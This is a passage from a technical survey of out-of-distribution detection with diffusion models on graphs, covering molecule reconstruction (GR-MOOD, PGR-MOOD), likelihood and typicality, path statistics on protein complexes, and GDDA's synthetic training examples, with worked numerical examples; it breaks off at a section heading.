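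None of these results measures how well the models detect new classes. The models are trained on the same network they search for outliers, so the training data includes the outliers, and the method depends on their being rare. In the transaction network, a new kind of scam would be absent from the training data but might be common later. A model trained only on earlier transactions could not learn the scam, so the scam should be easier to detect than an outlier, but the outlier tests do not measure how much easier.

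### GR-MOOD and the trouble with rebuilding molecules

Shen and colleagues applied reconstruction to whole molecules. Their first version, GR-MOOD, trains GDSS on a large chemical collection and then fine-tunes it on the ID molecules. It adds noise to each test molecule, rebuilds it, and uses a GNN to turn the original and the rebuilt molecule into vectors z and ẑ. It then computes their cosine similarity,

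z · ẑ / (‖z‖ ‖ẑ‖),

which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. A low similarity suggests that the molecule is OOD.

GR-MOOD was slow because it needed many denoising steps to reconstruct each molecule well, and a drug screen can involve an enormous number of molecules.

The similarities of ID and OOD molecules also overlapped heavily. Shen and colleagues give two reasons. Molecules from both groups share parts such as benzene rings, which makes their vectors similar. The model also tended to follow its input instead of pulling it towards the training data, so it rebuilt OOD molecules too faithfully.

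Ethanol and dimethyl ether illustrate the problem with vectors. After one round of message passing, their summed vectors were (5, 2) and (4, 3), which have a cosine similarity of 0.97, although the two substances have very different properties. If a model rebuilt one as the other, GR-MOOD's measure would hardly register the error.

### Fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance

The improved method, PGR-MOOD, compares molecules with the Fused Gromov-Wasserstein (FGW) distance, which looks for the cheapest way to match the atoms of one graph to those of another. Each graph's atoms share a total weight of 1, and a matching π states how much weight goes from atom i in the first graph to atom k in the second. The distance is

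FGW = min over π of Σ [α(A₁(i,j) − A₂(k,l))² + (1 − α)‖X₁(i) − X₂(k)‖²] πᵢₖ πⱼₗ.

The sum runs over all pairs of atoms i and j in the first graph and all pairs k and l in the second. The first term penalizes matching a bonded pair to an unbonded one, and the second penalizes matching atoms of different elements. Shen and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives both terms the same weight.

For ethanol (C–C–O) and dimethyl ether (C–O–C), there are two natural matchings:

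- **Match the elements.** Oxygen goes to oxygen and carbon to carbon, so the elements cost nothing. One bond is out of place, which creates four mismatches among the nine entries of the adjacency matrix. The cost is 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.22.
- **Match the positions.** The middle atoms go together, so the bonds cost nothing. Two of the three atoms now have the wrong element, each with a squared difference of 2. The cost is 0.5 × 4/3 = 0.67.

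The first matching gives the lower value, and splitting atoms between the two matchings doesn't lower it further, so the distance is 0.22. Renumbering the atoms would not change it. The matrix distance compares atoms that have the same number. That works for a graph and its own reconstruction, which keep the same numbering, but not for two separate molecules.

The choice of α affects which molecules seem close. Propane without its hydrogens is C–C–C, and its distance from ethanol is 0.33, so dimethyl ether is closer to ethanol. With α = 0.9, bonds matter more than elements, and the distances become 0.07 for propane and 0.13 for dimethyl ether, so propane is closer.

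### Prototype molecules in PGR-MOOD

PGR-MOOD does not rebuild test molecules at all. Before deployment, it generates a list of prototypes, artificial molecules that should be close to ID molecules and far from OOD ones. It makes each prototype in four steps:

1. It takes a batch of 128 training molecules and picks one at random as a starting point.
2. It adds noise to that molecule.
3. It runs the reverse equation with an extra term that lowers the average FGW distance to the batch and raises the distance to a set of stand-in OOD molecules.
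4. It adds the result to the list.

A training set of 12,800 molecules gives 100 prototypes. The detector computes a test molecule's FGW distance to each prototype and uses the smallest as the molecule's detection score.

PGR-MOOD needs stand-ins because real OOD molecules are not available during training. It generates them with a deliberately damaged copy of the diffusion model. The weights of each layer are multiplied by (I + cP), where I is the identity matrix, P is a perturbation matrix and c sets the amount of damage. The resulting molecules drift away from the training data, but not necessarily towards the kinds of molecules that the detector will receive.

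Shen and colleagues tested both methods on DrugOOD, a benchmark that splits molecules into ID and OOD by scaffold, size or assay (the laboratory test that measured them). The table gives AUROC for both methods, with MSP and the contrastive detector GOOD-D for comparison. IC50 and EC50 are measures of a compound's potency.

| Potency measure and split | MSP | GOOD-D | GR-MOOD | PGR-MOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
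| IC50, scaffold | 54.6% | 85.4% | 78.8% | 91.6% |
| IC50, size | 52.6% | 91.6% | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| IC50, assay | 58.2% | 81.4% | 61.9% | 83.7% |
| EC50, scaffold | 57.3% | 82.5% | 71.2% | 87.5% |
| EC50, size | 59.2% | 92.5% | 73.8% | 97.7% |
| EC50, assay | 48.2% | 65.2% | 60.2% | 86.7% |

Rebuilding each molecule averaged 69%, compared with 83% for GOOD-D, and scored lower than GOOD-D on every split. PGR-MOOD averaged 90%. In use, it was much faster than GR-MOOD but slightly slower than GOOD-D. Some of its error rates at strict thresholds remained high, including an FPR95 of 65% on the IC50 assay split.

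The FGW distance explains little of the improvement in AUROC. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with cosine similarity at the scoring stage, AUROC fell by only 0.5 to 2.1 points on four data sets. Removing the term that keeps prototypes close to ID molecules lowered AUROC by 3.3 to 5.9 points, and removing the term that pushes them away from the stand-ins lowered it by 1.1 to 2.6. FGW still guided how the prototypes were made in the cosine similarity test, so its full contribution may be larger.

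Most of the 21-point gain over GR-MOOD therefore seems to come from comparing each molecule with fixed references instead of with its own reconstruction. This makes PGR-MOOD a form of nearest-neighbour detection, in which the diffusion model supplies the neighbours. Its success is only weak evidence that ID molecules are easier to reconstruct. Repeating the test with ordinary training molecules as the references would show how much the diffusion model adds.

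All three DrugOOD splits count covariate shift as OOD, even though the molecules on both sides can belong to the same classes, such as active and inactive. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the same three splits in the same way. In a task like GDDA's, a detector that picks out new scaffolds with an AUROC of 91.6% would raise false alarms on many of the molecules it should accept.

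### OOD inputs that are easy to rebuild

The premise of detection by reconstruction, that OOD inputs have larger errors than ID inputs, can fail even with a perfect diffusion model. In the single-number example, the average error is 0.25x² + 0.25. An OOD input at x = 3 has an error of 2.5, but one at x = 0 has an error of 0.25, half that of a typical ID input. If all OOD inputs were close to 0, a detector that flags large errors would rank most of them as safer than typical ID inputs.

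Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, derived a general formula for this effect. At a given noise level, the average reconstruction error on OOD inputs minus that on ID inputs is

(V_OOD − V_ID) + (σ⁴/m²) × average of ‖∇ log p_t − ∇ log q_t‖².

V is the average error that remains when an ideal denoiser reconstructs data from the same group it was trained on. It is small for simple, uniform inputs. The second term measures how much the score function for ID data, ∇ log p_t, differs from the one for OOD data, ∇ log q_t, on noisy OOD inputs. This term is never negative, and it is the extra error from using a denoiser trained on the wrong data.

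If all OOD inputs are 0, V_OOD is 0 and V_ID is 0.5, so the first term is −0.5. Adding the penalty of 0.25 gives a total of −0.25. The OOD inputs are easier to rebuild because their simplicity outweighs the penalty.

Javid and colleagues found the same pattern in real pictures. They tested diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs of objects and animals, on pictures of house numbers. The models rebuilt the house numbers with less error than photographs like those in their training data. The penalty offset only 18% to 51% of the advantage the house numbers gained from being simple.

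A new class can also be easy to reconstruct because it lies between known ones. Suppose one known class has the value −1, another has 1, and a new class has 0. The table gives the average squared error of an ideal denoiser for the known classes, with m = 1.

| Noise level σ | Error on known classes | Error on the new class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.17 |

With little noise, the denoiser can identify which known class an input came from and restores it almost perfectly, but it moves inputs from the new class towards −1 or 1. With heavy noise, it cannot distinguish the known classes and returns a value near their average, which is where the new class lies. Javid and colleagues prove a version of this result for known classes of any dimension. The same model can therefore be a good or bad detector depending on the noise level, and the right level depends on the distances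 between classes.

Their remedy, DUO, combines reconstruction error with sensitivity, the amount by which the network's internal values change when the noisy input changes slightly. In the two-class example, a denoiser is most sensitive near 0, where a small change in the input determines which class it favours. DUO averaged an AUROC of 89.7% over 12 pairs of image sets, compared with 83.8% for the best earlier method.

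Some forms of reconstruction may still work. DDPM-OOD, another detector that uses reconstruction error, had an AUROC of 94.4% with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data. But with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, it got only 46.2%, while DUO got 65.7%. These two datasets contain similar photographs of different classes, which makes them a closer parallel to a new class of molecule or transaction.

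### The evidence on graphs

Javid and colleagues tested images and planned movements, not graphs. The clearest evidence of the same failure on graphs comes from autoencoders. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reconstruction-based Graph-Level Anomaly Detection*, trained one on small artificial graphs with two communities of five nodes. Any two nodes had a 70% chance of a link if they were in the same community and a 30% chance otherwise. The autoencoder then rebuilt unfamiliar graphs, where those chances were 90% and 10%, more accurately than its training graphs.

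The autoencoder had learned that links follow communities, and the unfamiliar graphs followed that rule more strictly than the training graphs. When the new graphs had a ring of nodes instead, the autoencoder rebuilt them worse than the training graphs, as detection by reconstruction assumes. Kim and colleagues also proved, for a simplified autoencoder with one linear layer, that a small training step on graphs with weaker communities reduces the error more on graphs with stronger ones.

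They also found the effect in real data. They trained an autoencoder on one class of protein graphs and used the other class as the anomalies, which is a test of new classes. AUROC was 76.7%, but it fell to 45.8% when they swapped the two classes. Detection can therefore work in one direction and do no better than chance in the other, and a team cannot tell from a single test which case it will face.

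A detector can recover some of this information by also treating unusually low errors as suspicious. Kim and colleagues' method, MUSE, gives the average and spread of a graph's errors to a second model, which learns what values are normal for ID graphs. Its AUROC on the proteins was 78.4%, averaged over both directions, compared with 61.3% for the plain autoencoder. A version that used only the average errors reached 74.4%. MUSE rebuilds node features as well as links, so the gain may not come entirely from the new way of using the errors.

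The evidence for diffusion models on graphs is less direct. Gavrilev and Burnaev's below-chance results on Reddit and Enron show that GDSS can reconstruct outliers better than ordinary nodes, but those outliers were in its training data. GR-MOOD's AUROC was above 50% on all six DrugOOD splits, so reconstructions of OOD molecules were on average less similar to the originals than those of in-distribution molecules, though often only slightly. Neither study held out a class while keeping the domain the same.

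The mathematics in *DUO* applies to any data with Gaussian noise, including the noisy matrices in GDSS, so working with graphs does not in general prevent the failure. It is most likely with simple molecules and regular payment patterns, because a denoiser needs little information to restore them. A team can check for it by leaving out each known class in turn, training the diffusion model on the rest, and comparing the errors at several noise levels.

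## Detection by likelihood and by the path from data to noise

A diffusion model can also score a graph without comparing it to a reconstruction. The model's score function determines a log-likelihood for each input, the logarithm of the density the model assigns to that input. If unfamiliar inputs have low density, a detector can use the negative log-likelihood as its detection score.

### From the score function to a likelihood

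The reverse equation adds new noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many different graphs. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, give a companion equation with no random term:

dG = [f_t(G) − ½ g_t² ∇ log p_t(G)] dt.

This is the probability-flow equation. Forward in time, it replaces the random noise with a deterministic push away from dense regions, which spreads the data out at the same rate. Graphs that follow it have the same distribution p_t at every time t as graphs that follow the noisy equation, but each graph has only one path to noise, which can be followed backward to recover the graph.

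Because paths never merge, a program can track the density along each one. The density falls where neighbouring paths move apart and rises where they move together. The change-of-variables formula adds up these changes:

log p₀(x₀) = log p₁(x₁) + ∫₀¹ div v_t(x_t) dt.

Here x₀ is the input, x₁ is the noise at the end of its path, p₁ is the known density of that noise, and v_t is the expression in square brackets above. The divergence, div v_t, measures how fast neighbouring paths move apart.

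Suppose each input is a single number, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the final noise has standard deviation 1. The flow then halves every value. An input of 2 becomes 1, where the noise density is 0.242. Values were twice as far apart before the flow, so the input's density is half that, or 0.121. Its log-likelihood is −1.42 − 0.69 = −2.11.

For a graph, the divergence is a sum with one term for every entry. Computing each term separately would be slow, so programs estimate the sum with random probes. Suppose there are two entries and the table of derivatives has rows (a, b) and (c, d), so the divergence is a + d. The probe (1, 1) gives a + b + c + d, and the probe (1, −1) gives a − b − c + d. Their average is a + d.

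Researchers often call this likelihood exact, and apart from numerical error it is exact for the flow that the network defines. But the network only approximates the true score function. According to *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022), a low value of the usual training loss does not guarantee that the flow's density is close to the data's density.

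### High likelihood for unfamiliar inputs

Likelihood can fail as a detection score even when the unfamiliar inputs look nothing like the training data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) discusses Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles. Glow gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than its training photographs, yet it never generated anything resembling a house number. A model trained on pictures of clothing gave its highest density to an all-black image, which it also never generated.

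Their explanation is that density and probability differ. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, and in high dimensions there is very little volume near the centre of a distribution. Suppose each input has 100 independent features, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density is

log p(x) = −91.9 − ½‖x‖²,

so the centre, where every feature is 0, is the most probable single point. But the squared distance from the centre, ‖x‖², averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. Almost all inputs therefore lie in a thin shell about 10 units from the centre. Fewer than one in ten trillion lie within 5 units of it.

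| Input | Squared distance from centre | Log-density | Gap from the ID average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical ID input | 100 | −141.9 | 0 |
| The centre | 0 | −91.9 | 50 |
| Typical input from a group with half the spread | 25 | −104.4 | 37.5 |
| One feature at 10 and the rest at 0 | 100 | −141.9 | 0 |

The group with half the spread represents simple inputs, which vary less than the training data. A detector that flags low likelihoods would rank nearly all of them as safer than any ID input, giving an AUROC close to 0%.

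Nalisnick and colleagues propose flagging likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. Their test takes a batch of M inputs and flags it if

|average of −log p(x) over the batch − H| > ε,

where H is the average of −log p(x) over the training data. To set ε, they draw many batches of the same size from ID data kept out of training and measure how much their averages vary. The test works on a single input when M = 1. In the example, the log-density of ID inputs has a standard deviation of 7, so a gap of 37.5 is easy to detect.

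The last row of the table shows a weakness of this test. One feature is 10 standard deviations from its mean, but the gap is 0 because the other 99 features are unusually close to theirs. Nalisnick and colleagues acknowledge that the test can fail when typical OOD inputs lie inside the region of typical ID inputs. The test detected the OOD pictures in several cases where likelihood had failed, but results for the same pair of data sets varied drastically between generative models. They also note that another team considered typicality as an explanation and decided it was not crucial.

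With a diffusion model, a detector can also make this check on the noise that an input maps to. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) explains for normalizing flows that the typical region is difficult to describe for arbitrary data, but for Gaussian noise it is the shell. The detector can therefore measure how far the input's noise is from the centre.

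### Held-out protein families

The most detailed test of diffusion likelihood on graphs is by Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs*. They used PDBbind, a database of 19,443 complexes, each a protein with a small molecule (the ligand) bound to it. The nodes of each graph are the ligand's atoms and the protein's nearby amino acids. Every node has a position and a type, such as carbon or glycine. The model represents each type as a learned vector, so it can add Gaussian noise to positions and types together.

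Seven protein families were held out of the training data as OOD sets. The model was also tested on a random validation set and on CASF2016, a benchmark whose closest relatives had been removed from the training data. The model was trained on 10,510 complexes without their binding strengths.

The families differ from the training data by domain. The usual task, predicting how strongly a ligand binds, has no classes, and the physics of binding is the same for every family. The study therefore tests detection of covariate shift, as the term is used here.

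Likelihoods mostly followed the expected order. They were highest for the training set, slightly lower for the validation set, lower again for CASF2016 and lowest for most of the held-out families. HIV proteases differed most from the training data. But likelihoods varied widely within each set and overlapped heavily with those of the training set. The spread was greater in sets with more varied ligands (r = 0.832), because an unfamiliar protein may bind a familiar ligand.

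The carbonic anhydrases were an exception. The model was not trained on this family, but it gave these complexes higher likelihoods than it gave the training data. Graber and colleagues attribute this to the complexes' simplicity, since their ligands have fewer atoms than those of any other set.

The dependence of density on graph size may contribute. A complex with n nodes has 3n − 3 free coordinates, and its log-density is a sum over all of them. Measuring positions in nanometres instead of ångströms adds 2.3 to the log-density for each coordinate, which is 131 for a complex with 20 nodes and 269 for one with 40, so a change of units can reverse which of the two has the higher likelihood. Dividing by the number of dimensions would largely remove this dependence, though perhaps not the preference for simple inputs. The transporter proteins had by far the largest ligands but only intermediate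 likelihoods, so size is not the only influence.

### Statistics of the path

To improve detection, Graber and colleagues added 18 statistics that mostly describe how a complex moves along its path to noise. They expected ID complexes to take short, smooth paths, because the training data determine the flow well in those regions. OOD complexes should take longer and more erratic ones. The main statistics are:

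- **Tortuosity**, which measures how far the path departs from a direct route. If a path goes 3 units in one direction and then 4 at a right angle, it covers 7 units to reach a point 5 units away, a ratio of 1.4.
- **Stiffness**, the largest change in velocity between nearby points.
- **Size and burstiness of the velocity**, which are high when the flow makes large, sudden corrections.
- **Acceleration**, which measures how abruptly the velocity changes over time.
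- **Flow energy**, the sum of each step's velocity multiplied by the movement in that direction.

Different statistics detect different problems. In the earlier example with known classes at −1 and 1 and a new class at 0, tortuosity would not detect the new class, because the pulls from the two known classes cancel and an input from the new class never moves, so its path does not wander. Stiffness would detect it, because at a noise level of 0.2, velocity changes about 24 times as fast with position near 0 as it does near a known class.

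The final detector uses the likelihood and the 18 path statistics, reduced to 15 combined features. It estimates one density for the features of ID complexes and another for those of OOD complexes. The detection score is

S(x) = log p_OOD(features of x) − log p_ID(features of x).

Graber and colleagues compared it with two alternatives that use GEMS, a GNN that predicts binding strength. One applies five standard anomaly detectors to GEMS's embeddings, and the table gives the best detector's result for each set. The other, Rate-In, measures how easily random removal of internal values disrupts GEMS.

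| OOD set | Path detector | GEMS embeddings | Rate-In |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV proteases | 96.3% | 92.2% | 85.9% |
| Carbonic anhydrases | 95.1% | 72.8% | 33.7% |
| Heat-shock proteins | 93.9% | 65.9% | 43.9% |
| Urokinases | 88.8% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| Kinases | 84.2% | 80.4% | 58.1% |
| Oestrogen receptors | 75.4% | 72.1% | 54.1% |
| CASF2016 | 70.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% |
| Transporters | 63.9% | 91.9% | 74.1% |

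The path detector's AUROC averaged 84%, against 78% for the embeddings. It ranged from 63.9% on the transporters, where the embeddings reached 91.9%, to 96.3%. At its chosen threshold, the path detector caught only 30% of transporter complexes and wrongly flagged about 10% of ID ones. GEMS may have had an advantage on the transporters because its inputs include features from protein language models, which could identify the family. The diffusion model received only the types and positions of amino acids near the ligand.

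### Labelled examples in the final detector

Graber and colleagues describe their method as unsupervised, which is accurate for the diffusion model. That model needs no binding strengths or OOD examples, but the final detector needs both ID and OOD complexes. For each held-out family, they split the OOD complexes into three parts, one to estimate p_OOD, one to choose the threshold and one to test the detector. The detector that flagged HIV proteases as OOD was therefore built using other HIV proteases.

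The AUROC figures show that the features contain enough information to recognize a protein family from examples. A team that deploys a monitor will not have examples of the new families the monitor needs to detect, and the figures do not measure detection in that case. A direct test would estimate p_OOD from six families and measure detection on the seventh.

The comparison with embeddings is also uneven. The anomaly detectors were trained on ID embeddings alone, although choosing the best of five for each set favours them. This makes the transporter result more striking, because the path detector scored 28 points lower even though it had transporter examples.

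The labelled examples could also explain the success with carbonic anhydrases. Graber and colleagues credit the path statistics with correcting the misleading likelihoods, but a detector given examples of carbonic anhydrases can learn that an unusually high likelihood is itself a sign of this family. Running the same detector on likelihood alone would separate the two explanations. They do not report an AUROC for this, so the contribution of the path statistics remains unclear.

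Another complication is that the ID complexes in the results came from the diffusion model's training data. A model can behave differently on complexes it trained on than on new ones of the same kind, and the validation set did have slightly lower likelihoods than the training set. Some of the measured separation may therefore reflect whether the model trained on a complex, rather than whether the complex is OOD. Testing whether the detector can distinguish validation complexes from training ones would measure this effect. Rate-In could not distinguish them (AUROC 50.3%), but the study does not report this AUROC for the path detector.

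### Likelihood and prediction errors

A likelihood that separates ID and OOD inputs poorly can still be useful if it indicates where another model makes mistakes. Graber and colleagues trained GEMS on the same complexes as the diffusion model and compared the two models across eight sets: the validation set, CASF2016 and six of the held-out families. Sets with a lower median likelihood tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of −0.880 between median likelihood and mean absolute error. Median likelihood also had a correlation of 0.750 with R², a measure of how much of the variation in binding strength GEMS explained.

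This is promising because the diffusion model had no access to GEMS or to binding strengths. But with only eight sets, the correlation is imprecise. Even if the sets are treated as a random sample, a standard 95% interval for −0.880 runs from about −0.98 to −0.46. The calculation also leaves out the carbonic anhydrases, the one family whose likelihoods were known to be misleading, and in deployment nobody would know in advance which family to leave out.

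The relation between likelihood and error was looser for single complexes. Graber and colleagues fitted a band of exponential curves to the likelihoods and errors of a random sample from each set, then checked the band against all 6,223 complexes outside the training set. About 76% of the errors fell inside the band, 15% below it and 9% above it. A low median likelihood for a new batch of complexes is therefore a better reason for caution than a low likelihood for a single complex.

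### The error bound

Graber and colleagues also prove a bound on the error of a separate prediction model. Let L(x) be the negative log-likelihood of a complex, with mean L̄ and standard deviation s over ID complexes, and let e(x) be the prediction error. They assume that some function φ, which never decreases, satisfies e(x) ≤ φ(L(x)) for almost every complex. Then for any margin a > 0,

P_ID(e(x) > φ(L̄ + a)) ≤ s²/a².

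The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which implies that at most a share s²/a² of ID complexes have L(x) > L̄ + a. The rest have errors of at most φ(L̄ + a). With a = 3s, for example, at most 1/9 (about 11%) of ID complexes can have errors above φ(L̄ + 3s).

The probability in this bound covers only ID complexes, so it doesn't limit how often the model makes large errors on a new protein family, which are the errors a monitor is meant to catch. Graber and colleagues note that complexes with a low likelihood fall outside the guarantee. The carbonic anhydrases show a more serious problem, which is that an unfamiliar complex can have a high likelihood and so appear to be covered.

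The assumption about φ is also difficult to verify. It requires the largest possible error to stay under a limit that can only rise as complexes become less likely. Graber and colleagues suggest fitting this limit to held-out data, but a curve that lies above every error in a sample can still lie below later errors.

The last step of the proof does not require L to be a likelihood. The same inequality would hold if L were the number of atoms in the complex, as long as a suitable φ existed. The evidence that likelihood is a good warning sign therefore comes from the measured correlation, and the theorem adds little to it. Neither the correlation nor the theorem answers the earlier objection that unfamiliarity and error are different.

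### New domains and new classes in one number

Graber and colleagues wanted to detect new domains. Likelihood has a basic problem when a detector should instead accept known classes from new domains. It depends on the whole input, so either a new colour or a new digit can lower it, and the total is not enough to tell which one did.

Suppose colour and shape are independent in the digit graphs, so each contributes separately to the log-likelihood. Every node has a colour, while a new shape changes only some nodes. Say cyan lowers the log-likelihood by 70, green by 40, and the unfamiliar shape of an 8 by 20.

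| Test graph | Should the detector flag it? | Drop from colour | Drop from shape | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green 6 | no | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Green 8 | yes | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Cyan 6 | no | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Cyan 8 | yes | 70 | 20 | 90 |

The green 8 looks more familiar than the cyan 6, so no threshold gives the right answer for all four graphs. A red 8 would drop by only 20 and look more familiar than any of the four. The ranking is correct within a single colour, but a detector that uses only the total cannot use that ranking.

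The closest experimental evidence comes from images. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues trained generative models on ordinary photographs and tested whether the models could detect corrupted versions of similar photographs. The corruptions included noise, blur and changes in contrast at five levels of severity. The table gives average AUROC, with corrupted photographs as the OOD inputs.

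| Model and detection score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet200 |
|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 57.7% | 36.2% |
| Glow, gradient length | 41.6% | 51.0% |
| Glow, both combined | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| CovariateFlow, likelihood | 58.3% | 25.5% |
| CovariateFlow, both combined | 74.9% | 72.3% |
| Diffusion model, reconstruction error | 67.5% | 62.9% |

CovariateFlow is a normalizing flow that models the fine detail of an image given a blurred copy. Gradient length is the length of ∇ log p(x), the score function for data without noise. The combined score adds the absolute deviations of the likelihood and the gradient length from their training averages, each measured in standard deviations. An image whose likelihood is 2 standard deviations above its training average and whose gradient length is 1 below gets a score of 3.

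On ImageNet200, likelihood detected corrupted photographs worse than chance, because they tended to have higher likelihoods than clean ones. Noise lowered a photograph's likelihood, but blur and colour changes raised it. Gradient length was good at detecting blur and colour changes and poor at detecting noise, so combining it with likelihood improved detection.

An average AUROC near 50%, which a team might welcome if it wants its detector to ignore covariate shift, can conceal two kinds of mistake. A detector with an AUROC of 95% on noise and 20% on blur would average 57.5%, but it would raise false alarms on noisy pictures of known classes. If blur also raised the likelihood of unknown classes, the detector could miss blurred pictures from those classes.

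These results concern images, and Viviers and colleagues tested their diffusion model only by reconstruction error. The results are still relevant to diffusion likelihoods, because the probability-flow equation defines a continuous normalizing flow, as *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) explains. A diffusion model trained on graphs might respond differently to changes of domain. A counterpart to a blurred image would be a payment network with missing transactions, which is simpler than the complete network.

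### Several statistics to identify the kind of shift

Several scores might distinguish a new domain from a new class if a single score can't. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) supports this idea. It proves that for almost any single-number score, there are two different OOD distributions that both produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the ID data.

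In the 100-feature example, likelihood depends only on distance from the centre. One OOD group could contain only inputs whose first feature is positive, and another only those whose first feature is negative. Both groups have the same distribution of distances as the ID data, so likelihood cannot distinguish either group from the ID data or from the other group. The theorem does not show that real shifts are like this. The same construction works against a detector that uses several statistics whenever different inputs can have the same values for all of them, so adding statistics reduces the problem without eliminating it.

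Their method, DISC, adds noise to an image at 10 or 20 levels and has a diffusion model remove it. At each level, it compares the noisy and denoised versions using several measures, including differences in pixels, structure and texture. Like Graber and colleagues' statistics, these measures record how a result changes with the noise level, but they do not describe movement along the probability flow.

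Jaziri and colleagues then trained a small classifier to identify the type of shift. With ImageNet as the ID data, the shifted images included corrupted photographs, unusual natural photographs and handwritten digits. The classifier's accuracy was 62% with DISC's statistics and 34% with the pooled scores of ordinary detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, its accuracy was 71% with either input. In some settings, several ordinary detectors together may therefore provide much of the information that DISC does.

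These image results do not establish that path statistics can separate new domains from new classes. Jaziri and colleagues treated each corruption or data set as its own category and trained the classifier on labelled examples of the categories they tested. When they used k-means clustering to group the images without labels, accuracy with DISC fell to 48% on ImageNet and 51% on CIFAR-10.

A team working with graphs could create labelled examples by holding out known domains and classes in turn. For the coloured digits, it could train one diffusion model without yellow digits and another without 6s, then fit a classifier that accepts the yellow digits and rejects the 6s. The classifier would be useful only if the path statistics of an 8 were closer to those of the held-out 6s than to those of the held-out yellow digits.

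## Training a detector on examples made by a diffusion model

GDDA uses its diffusion model only to make artificial training examples, from which an energy-based detector learns which changes to accept and which to reject. Unlike detectors based on reconstruction or likelihood, it does not run the diffusion model on test graphs, so scoring a test graph takes about as much computation as with a plain energy detector.

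### The task and the artificial examples

In the coloured-digit task of He and colleagues, the detector should accept a cyan 6 and reject a cyan 8, but the labelled training graphs contain no cyan digits and no 8s.

GDDA makes substitutes for both in two phases. It first splits each graph's vector into a semantic part, intended to hold the class, and a style part, intended to hold the domain's traits. A diffusion model then generates unfamiliar versions of these parts. GDDA joins a familiar semantic part to an unfamiliar style part to make a pseudo-ID example, which stands in for the cyan 6. It joins two unfamiliar parts to make a pseudo-OOD example, which stands in for the cyan 8.

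GDDA generates its pseudo-OOD examples as vectors rather than as digits or molecules, so nobody can inspect one to check whether it belongs to a new class.

### Splitting the graph vector

From the graph vector h, two encoders compute the semantic part c = E_c(h) and the style part s = E_s(h), whose lengths add up to that of h. A decoder D joins them again into a reconstruction ĥ = D(c, s). Applying the encoders to ĥ gives ĉ and ŝ. Three losses train these networks:

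- **Reconstruction loss:** |h − ĥ| + |c − ĉ| + |s − ŝ|. This keeps the two parts from losing information about the graph.
- **Similarity loss:** GDDA replaces s with random numbers s′ from a standard normal distribution and decodes h′ = D(c, s′). The loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for h′ and those for ĥ, which is zero when they are equal.
- **Classification loss:** the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct class for h′.

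The total loss is the reconstruction loss plus the weighted similarity and classification losses. Suppose the classifier gives a red 6 a 90% probability of being a 6 with its own style, but only 50% with a random style. The similarity loss is then 0.51 and the classification loss is 0.69. If the probability were 90% with either style, the losses would be 0 and 0.11. Training therefore favours a decoder whose style input doesn't affect the predicted class.

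### The two reverse equations

GDDA next trains a diffusion model on the semantic and style parts of the training graphs. It generates new parts with the reverse equations of GDSS, applied to c and s instead of node features and links, with one added factor in each:

dc = [f₁(c) − (1 − λ_c) g₁² ∇_c log p_t(c, s)] dt + g₁ dw₁

ds = [f₂(s) − (1 − λ_s) g₂² ∇_s log p_t(c, s)] dt + g₂ dw₂

When λ_c and λ_s are zero, these are the ordinary equations, which generate parts like those of the training graphs. A positive value weakens the pull towards common values, so more of the generated parts are unusual.

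| Example | λ_c | λ_s | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-ID | 0 | not 0 | A known class in a new domain |
| Pseudo-OOD | not 0 | not 0 | An unknown class in a new domain |

The decoder from the first phase joins each pair of parts into a graph vector.

The gradient for c also depends on s. When λ_s produces a style the network did not train on, the network has to estimate the gradient for c at that style, so setting λ_c to zero does not guarantee a familiar semantic part.

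### The energy loss

The detector learns to give low energy to real training graphs and pseudo-ID examples, and high energy to pseudo-OOD examples. The energy loss has two terms:

average over ID examples of max(0, E − m_in)² + average over pseudo-OOD examples of max(0, m_out − E)².

The team chooses the margins m_in and m_out, which are energies. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −1, an ID example at −6 adds nothing to the loss, and one at −3 adds (−3 + 5)² = 4. A pseudo-OOD example at −2 adds 1. The paper's formula subtracts the graph vector from the margin before computing the energy, which is almost certainly a misprint.

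GDDA adds this loss to the ordinary classification loss and minimizes the total for the training domain where it is highest. This is the only step that uses the domain labels.

Like the test graphs, the training examples include no new classes in familiar domains. Suppose a detector adds 0.6 to a graph's score for an unfamiliar semantic part and 0.6 for an unfamiliar style, and flags scores above 1. Real ID graphs score 0, pseudo-ID examples score 0.6 and pseudo-OOD examples score 1.2, so the detector classifies all its training examples correctly. But it would wrongly accept a red 8, which scores only 0.6 because its class is new but its color is familiar.

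Generating some pseudo-OOD examples with λ_s set to zero could fill this gap. For photographs, *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) proposes a similar method that changes an image's semantic content while keeping varying amounts of its other traits.

### MOOD and the size of the perturbation

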